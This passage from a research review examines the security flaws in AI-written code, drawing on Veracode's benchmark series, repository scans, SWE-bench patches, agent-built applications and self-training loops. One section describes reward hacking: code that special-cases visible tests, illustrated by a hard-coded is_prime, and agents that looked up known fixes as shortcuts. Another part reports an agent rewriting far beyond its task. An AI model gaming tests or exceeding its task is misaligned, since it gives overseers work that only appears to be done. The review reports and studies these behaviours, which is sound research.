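Wu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from SecCoderX, arguing that its models already had latent knowledge of secure coding. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes writes, so the models must have produced some secure solutions from the start. But the judge was trained on human-labelled vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1's explanations of them, so the models still got outside help in telling which solutions were secure.

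### Veracode's results from 2025 and 2026

One of the longest series of results on current commercial models comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. It benefits if people distrust AI-written code, and it scores the models with its own scanner. But it has used the same 80 tasks throughout, so the series can show whether new models do better.

Each task described in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) is a function with part of its code replaced by a comment describing what the missing code should do. There are five tasks for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection, where an attacker writes false entries into a program's records. The scanner checks only for the weakness in question, and nobody tests whether the code works. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and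 found that code rarely passed by leaving out the requested functionality.

| Edition | Average pass rate | Highest score reported in that edition |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55%, over 100 models | not given here |
| October 2025 | most new models at 50–59% | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | 55%, all models so far | GPT-5 series with reasoning, 70–72% |
| July 2026 | 56%, 11 models | GPT-5.5, 68% |
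| October 2026 | 62%, 18 models | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

In October 2025, GPT-5 passed 70% of the 80 tasks, and GPT-5-chat, a version that does not reason before answering, passed 52%. The gap of about 14 tasks is too large to be likely by chance. Veracode suggests that OpenAI's training for reasoning improved security. But nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the two models came from the same pretraining run. GPT-5 also uses more computation on each answer, and the gap could reflect that rather than what the models learned.

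Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that, across all models tested by July 2026, reasoning models averaged 56% and others 51%. So most reasoning models have not gained as much as GPT-5 did. In *SecPI* (2026), a more direct test of training, fine-tuning reasoning models to think about security made them write more code that was both correct and secure, even when the prompt didn't mention security. The content of the reasoning training seems to matter, not just the extra time.

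In late October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful improvement since the series began. The average had risen by six points in three months, though only one model, Qwen 3.7-Max, was in both the July and October groups. Veracode called 73% a clear break from a previous high of 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% a year earlier, so the best score had hardly moved. More companies' models were getting close to it, however.

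Other tests can rank the same models differently. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure coding, had models build whole applications. In November 2026 it gave GPT-6 Luna a risk score of 19.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 a risk score of 43.6, whereas Veracode had rated Opus 5.5 seven points better than Luna.

In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), Veracode attributes the long plateau partly to public code. It argues that training data contains many database queries built by joining strings and far fewer safe ones, and that models write the more common kind. Veracode gives no counts, and its own results don't fit the argument well. Models passed 82% of the SQL injection tasks, which should be among their worst if they just copied a mostly unsafe pattern. Either safe queries are more common in the relevant training data than Veracode assumes, or later training has made the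 models more likely to write them.

The Java results better fit the idea that models write insecure code because public code contains it. Models passed only 29% of the Java tasks, compared with 57% to 62% for the other languages, and Veracode suspects that the models learned from old Java code. Nobody has tested this by comparing new and old Java in the training data.

Veracode has changed its explanation of cross-site scripting. In July 2026, when models passed 15% of those tasks, it blamed a limit in the design of language models, which it said more training data would not solve. In October it said most of the overall improvement came from cross-site scripting, and called it the easiest weakness to fix by recognising patterns. The published rate had risen only to 18%, but the four rates for October average about 50%, not 62%, so they apparently include all the older models too. If so, the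 newest models must be well above 18%. A flaw that becomes much rarer within a few months was probably not a fixed limit, but it is unknown whether better data or better post-training reduced it.

### Swallowed errors, over-engineering and special-cased tests

Users of coding assistants often complain of three other defects, and public code is a less obvious source for some of them. To trace each defect, researchers would need to count it in human code, in a base model's output and in the output of the assistant made from that model, all on similar tasks. None of the studies discussed here did this for any of them, so the evidence about their origin is indirect.

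A program swallows an error when it catches the error and carries on without reporting or fixing it:

```python
try:
    save_order(order)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If saving fails, the customer's order disappears and nobody finds out. Programmers wrote code like this long before language models did, and both Pylint and Bandit have rules against it. A base model could easily have learned it from their code. Rewards might also encourage it, since a program that crashes usually fails its test, while one that hides the error and returns a default value may pass.

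Where the handlers appear could help separate the two explanations. A model that imitates human code should put them where people do, such as around network requests and file operations. If a post-trained model also puts them around simple calculations, where its base model and human programmers rarely do, post-training is the more likely cause.

Over-engineering means adding checks, options or layers that the task doesn't need. Public projects contain plenty of elaborate code, and a model may copy the style of a large framework into a small script. However, in Improta and colleagues' comparison with GitHub code, the models' functions were only about half as long as the human ones. A short function can still have needless parts, but the result gives reason to doubt that models simply inherit a general habit of writing too much.

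Some forms of post-training do encourage models to add code. SecCoderX lets a program grow by half without penalty but penalises it for shrinking by more than 30%. Wu and colleagues chose these limits because security fixes usually add code, such as `if` checks or `try` blocks. SRCode gives a bonus for every token that its teacher model identifies as protective, so adding protective code can increase the reward. Both rewards could lead models to over-engineer, but neither result shows that the trained models do so.

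A model could also learn to over-engineer from examples in its post-training. The secure programs that GPT-4o and Claude wrote for Secure-Instruct average 50 lines, though each one only has to illustrate a single weakness. If a model trained on them starts to write longer programs, the direct cause is other models' code, not public code or a reward. An increase in over-engineering after post-training would therefore not be enough to show that rewards caused it.

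Code that special-cases the tests is the hardest of the three to explain by public code. Suppose the tests check only that 7 is prime and 12 is not:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n == 7
```

The function passes both tests and is useless for anything else. Programmers have little reason to publish such code, so a base model's training data should contain few examples of it. Training that rewards passing tests, however, also rewards code like this. The Qwen Team's agents, which looked up known fixes, show that such training can produce shortcuts, but not how much it changes the rate of hard-coded answers. Training the same base model twice, once with tests visible to the model and once with hidden tests that change, could measure that effect, because only the visible tests reward a hard-coded answer.

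The closest comparison with numbers is for training that rewards secure code instead of code that passes tests. Wu and colleagues compared CodeLlama-7B-Instruct before and after training with ProSec, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer fixed code over vulnerable code. They tested it on general programming tasks and on tasks where security matters.

| Measure | Before ProSec | After ProSec |
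|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, solved at the first attempt | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| MBPP+, solved at the first attempt | 37.6% | 38.7% |
| CyberSecEval, judged secure | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| CyberSecEval, functionality | 36.3% | 13.9% |
| CWEval, judged secure | 23.5% | 16.0% |
| CWEval, functionality | 42.5% | 27.4% |

The model solved as many general tasks on the first attempt as it had before, so its general programming ability had not declined. But on tasks where security mattered, its code implemented much less of the requested functionality. That code looked more secure on CyberSecEval, which has no functional tests. On CWEval, which runs the programs, it was less functional and less secure. The most likely explanation is that the training taught the model to avoid code that looked risky, even when the task needed it.

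This is a good candidate for a reward-driven defect, because the loss appears in the same model after training and mainly where the training applied. The evidence is limited because Wu and colleagues were comparing ProSec with their own method, and another language model scored functionality on CyberSecEval. The training also did some damage to general coding ability. With ten attempts per problem, CodeLlama solved 57% of HumanEval+ before ProSec and 35% afterwards, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell by 20 points even with one attempt.

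## Code from deployed assistants and agents, compared with human code

To study the AI-written code that reaches real software, researchers search public projects for it. Programmers, not researchers, chose the tasks, so the flaw rates are closer to everyday rates than the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found in scenarios chosen for their risk.

Field data are less useful for finding causes. Source files don't record which lines a model wrote, so researchers rely on comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" or on the author named in a commit. Many people who use these tools leave no such comment, and those who do may be unusual. Programmers also choose which suggestions to keep, and then edit them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-written commits, describes a Microsoft project in which Copilot wrote code that launched another program with the risky setting `shell=True`, which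 a human developer later removed. A scan after that correction would count the code as safe. The tools' training data are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot check how common a flaw was in them.

### Two scans of code labelled as AI-written

Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot". They kept 733 files, 672 from Copilot and the rest from CodeWhisperer and Codeium. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, ran a larger search in February 2024 and collected 7,703 files from four tools, over 90% of them from ChatGPT. They dropped 586 files in which no comment named the tool.

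| | Fu and colleagues | Schreiber and Tippe |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser | CodeQL plus Bandit or ESLint, with warnings checked by hand | CodeQL |
| All files with a weakness | 27% | 12% |
| Python | 30% | 16% (ChatGPT), 19% (Copilot) |
| JavaScript | 24% | 9% (both tools) |
| TypeScript | not studied | 3% (ChatGPT), 7% (Copilot) |

Both scans cover early tools and are now out of date. The extra analysers probably explain part of the gap between their results. In both, Python files had weaknesses more often than JavaScript files, but people use the two languages for different work.

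Many of the findings are not serious. The most frequent weakness in the first scan was the use of predictable random numbers (CWE-330), which accounted for 114 of 628 findings. Fu and colleagues often found this weakness in game code, where it is usually harmless, though it would be dangerous in a password-reset link. Code injection, cross-site scripting and operating system command injection came next, while SQL injection made up only 4%. In the second scan, 136 of the 238 findings in Copilot's Python were variables that the program sets but never uses (CWE-563). Another 51 concerned errors that the program catches and ignores, or catches too broadly.

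Humans may also have written some of the flawed code. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, and the first security-relevant finding was typically 43 lines below it.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether Copilot Chat, which ran on GPT-4, could repair 295 of the weaknesses. A bare "fix" command removed 19% of them, and a prompt that included the analyser's warning removed 55%. For predictable random numbers, the warning raised the number of repairs from 5 to 54 out of 55, so the model could fix this flaw when the prompt identified it. It repaired none of the 15 command injections with any prompt, which looks more like a lack of ability. However, a different model may have written the code.

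### A matched comparison with human code

Neither scan included human code. Improta and colleagues point out that direct security comparisons between human and AI code are still few and narrow. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the fairest one so far for code in real projects, in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They looked for comments, up to the end of 2025, that named any of 11 AI tools, and identified the function or file each comment described. They paired that code with human code of similar length, in the same language, from the same project before its first labelled AI commit.

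CodeQL raised 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.6 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. Unused variables and code that never runs were the two most common weaknesses in both groups. Human code contained more hard-coded secrets. A larger share of the warnings in AI code were about error handling, including errors that the program detects and ignores. This is some evidence that AI code ignores detected errors more often than human code does, but the comparison didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether post-training is responsible.

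Both groups had similar flaws, as one would expect if models imitate people. But the programmers had chosen and edited the AI code to fit their projects, which would make the groups more alike whatever the model had learned.

Mao and colleagues found fewer high-risk alerts in AI code than in human code for Python and Java, and more for C. This is roughly the reverse of what Improta and colleagues found for unedited model output. The two studies used different analysers, and human editing may account for some of the difference.

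Another problem is that people and models get different work. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which identified AI code with a detector instead of relying on comments, found it in the 1,000 top GitHub repositories mainly in tests, documentation and routine connecting code. People still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings, where they had more opportunity to make serious mistakes. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task, with or without an assistant. Schreiber and Tippe cite two such experiments. In one, people with an assistant introduced more vulnerabilities than the control group, and in the other they did better.

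### Patches for more than 20,000 reported issues

SWE-bench is a collection of problems reported on GitHub, each with the change developers made to solve it. For *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) had Llama 3.3, a post-trained 70-billion-parameter model, write its own solutions to 21,294 of these problems. They gave the model each problem's description and the files the developers had changed, and it rewrote those files in full. They then counted the new vulnerabilities in the model's code and in the developers' code. To limit false alarms, they accepted a vulnerability only if two of three analysers found it in the same file.

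By this rule, Llama added 185 vulnerabilities and the developers added 20, a difference that the study describes as nearly ninefold. The 185 appears to be a count of files with at least one vulnerability. The developers' 20 were in 17 files, so counting files for both would make the ratio about eleven. The choice of analyser matters much more:

| Analyser | New findings, Llama 3.3 | New findings, developers |
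|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 323 | 9 |
| CodeQL | 62 | 41 |
| Bandit | 1,055 | 1,348 |

Judged by Bandit alone, the developers' code looks less secure than the model's. Less than 1% of Llama's patches had flaws that passed the two-analyser rule.

Llama's most common flaws were command injection (97 cases) and eval injection (54), in which a program runs text from a user as code. In one case, it passed users' strings to Python's `eval()`, whereas the developers' code checked such strings strictly. Another issue asked for better password hashing, but Llama's solution included the outdated MD5 algorithm.

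The developers' patches contained no eval injection and no weak cryptography. Sajadi and colleagues conclude that models do more than repeat human mistakes. The difference in eval injection is unlikely to be chance. About a quarter of Llama's flaws were of this type, so if the developers' 20 flaws had the same mix, around five would be eval injection. Llama's patches had only 12 cases of weak cryptography, so the same mix would include about one among the developers' flaws, and finding none is only weak evidence of a difference.

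Three agents also worked on 2,294 of the issues. OpenHands added 195 vulnerabilities, AutoCodeRover 3 and Honeycomb 2. Of the 195, 47 were in tests or in scripts for reproducing a problem, and three issues accounted for 124 of the rest. For one of those issues, OpenHands produced a change of more than 500,000 lines. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover ran on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model's training data can't explain why one added so many more flaws than the other. OpenHands had more freedom to run commands and create files, and sometimes rewrote far more than the task needed.

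### What a rate above the human one means

Llama's high rate is consistent with models mirroring public code as a whole. The developers' changes in this comparison had been accepted by 49 popular Python projects, while Llama's patches were analysed without that screening. Suppose 30% of all public code uses `eval()` for a certain task, but only 3% of the code in well-run projects does. A model that reproduced the public rate exactly would make the mistake ten times as often as those projects' developers.

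Still, Sajadi and colleagues' result is evidence against the stronger claim that a model matches the quality of the project it is working on. Llama had the project's files in its context but used methods that its developers avoided. It may have been influenced too little by those files, or it may have failed to infer why the code checked its inputs. Post-training that rewards short, direct solutions could have the same effect.

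A flaw rate below the human one is just as ambiguous. A model that imitates people can still have a lower rate when sampled at low temperature, and reviewers remove some of the model's mistakes before anyone scans the code.

### Agents in 2026

Two security companies tested newer agents on building whole applications. Both companies sell tools for finding flaws, so they benefit from alarming results, and both used their own tools to count the flaws. Neither had human programmers build the same applications for comparison.

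The first, Theori, scanned 28 applications with its product Xint. According to Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 27 of them, all small versions of a link shortener or a message board. The other was a large, mature website system that people had originally built and that Theori asked AI to make more secure (Leano 2026, *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?*). The next table lists some of the 434 findings. The split for injection is calculated from the report's totals.

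| Type of flaw | 27 small applications | One large application |
|---|---|---|
| Missing limits on resources | 71 | 22 |
| Faulty permission checks | 22 | 66 |
| Weak credentials and exposed secrets | 18 | 0 |
| Cross-site scripting and similar injection | 3 | 32 |
| Command or code injection | 0 | 9 |
| All findings, including other types | 196 | 238 |

Theori had expected many injection flaws, because public code contains so many, but reports that they barely appeared. That is true of the small applications, where they made up 3 of 196 findings, but in the large one they made up 41 of 238 (17%). Some of those 41 may have come from the older human code. Of the 23 critical findings in the small applications, 11 involved exposed secrets, such as a default key that lets an attacker forge a login. Xint rechecked the findings against the code but did not test them with live attacks.

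The second company, DryRun Security, had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a family web application and a browser game. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability. The scans found 143 issues, but the six finished programs contained 53. A scan of the web application before the agents started had found nine.

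SQL injection is rare in new small applications, which fits Veracode's finding that models pass most SQL tasks. The models may still be imitating public code just as much. Modern web frameworks usually build queries safely, so a model that copies typical framework code also copies the safe query.

### Flaws from templates and flaws that need knowledge of the system

Of the flaws in these tests, the default secrets are the most likely to come from imitation. A quick-start guide often includes a placeholder key so that the example runs immediately, and a model that reproduces the guide reproduces the key. Replacing it takes one line and little skill. Xint suggests this origin but labels it a hypothesis, and it gives no count of such keys in public code. Mao and colleagues found more hard-coded secrets in human code than in AI code, which at least shows that the habit is common among people.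 Post-training that only rewards working code would do little to remove the habit from models, since a program with a default key still passes its tests.

Other flaws depend on facts from across the program or outside it. To limit requests, a programmer has to know how much traffic the service should handle, which often isn't in the code. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that models still struggle with flaws that require "system-level understanding" (*The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*). Checking that a user owns a post is easy, but a large application may need consistent permission rules at hundreds of points. Faulty permission checks made up 11% of the findings in Theori's small applications and 28% in the large one, though one large application is too few to establish that size was the reason.

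DryRun's results contain clearer signs of capability errors. Every program included a rate limiter, code that limits how often someone can make requests, but no agent connected it to the application. In the game, the agents correctly checked logins for ordinary web requests but not for WebSockets, a second type of connection to the same server. The agents could evidently write both protections. Public code probably contains few rate limiters that someone wrote and never switched on, so the agents more likely failed to keep track of the whole program than copied the mistake.

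When the agent wrote no limiter at all, the cause is harder to identify. Xint notes that example code seldom includes one, so the model could be imitating the omission. It may also not have known how much traffic to expect. Giving agents the expected traffic in the prompt would help separate these two causes. If they then added suitable limits, they had lacked information rather than skill.

### When model-written code becomes training data

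Fu and colleagues warned of a "vicious cycle", in which a model writes flawed code, programmers publish it, and the next model learns from it. Programmers are already publishing flawed code written by models. *AI Code in the Wild* found that AI tools wrote a substantial share of new code in the top repositories, and that nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects. It attributes these similarities to the projects' use of the same models, although programmers could also have copied the same tutorial.

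Researchers have tested the training step only in simplified form. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) had four small code models write programs, fine-tuned each model on 5,000 of its own programs, and repeated this for five rounds. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved at the first attempt.

| Model | At the start | After five rounds, no filter | After five rounds, best filter |
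|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 |

Some filters used fixed rules, such as keeping only code that compiles. Others had the model score its own programs. Every model got worse with every filter, and no filter was consistently best. Self-review failed most clearly when the model's scores for its own code rose even as the code solved fewer problems.

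A short calculation explains how self-review can stop working. If a model writes program c with probability p(c) and the filter accepts it with probability r(c), the share of c in the next training set is

p(c) × r(c) / (sum of p × r over all programs)

If the model accepts everything it is likely to write at the same rate, r cancels out and the share is p(c), the same as it would be without a filter.

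These experiments are harsher than real training because the training data included no new human code and the filters did not test whether programs gave correct answers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) retrained a code model on its predecessor's output for ten generations and found that its predictions became more erratic. It mentions vulnerabilities only as a possible consequence. Song and colleagues measured correctness, not security. Training on model-written code can also help when someone selects or repairs the code well, as it did in the experiments with rewritten functions and secure examples.

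Next-token theory predicts that the loop would make common security flaws more common and rare ones rarer, unless post-training or human review changed the model's code first. Suppose 70% of the human code for some task is insecure, as in the earlier database example, where a model sampled at a temperature of 0.2 wrote the insecure version about 98.6% of the time. If 30% of the next training set comes from that model and the rest is human, the insecure share rises to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 98.6%, or about 79%. If only 30% of the human code is insecure, the same process lowers the share to about 21%. None of these studies followed a specific flaw through successive rounds of training.
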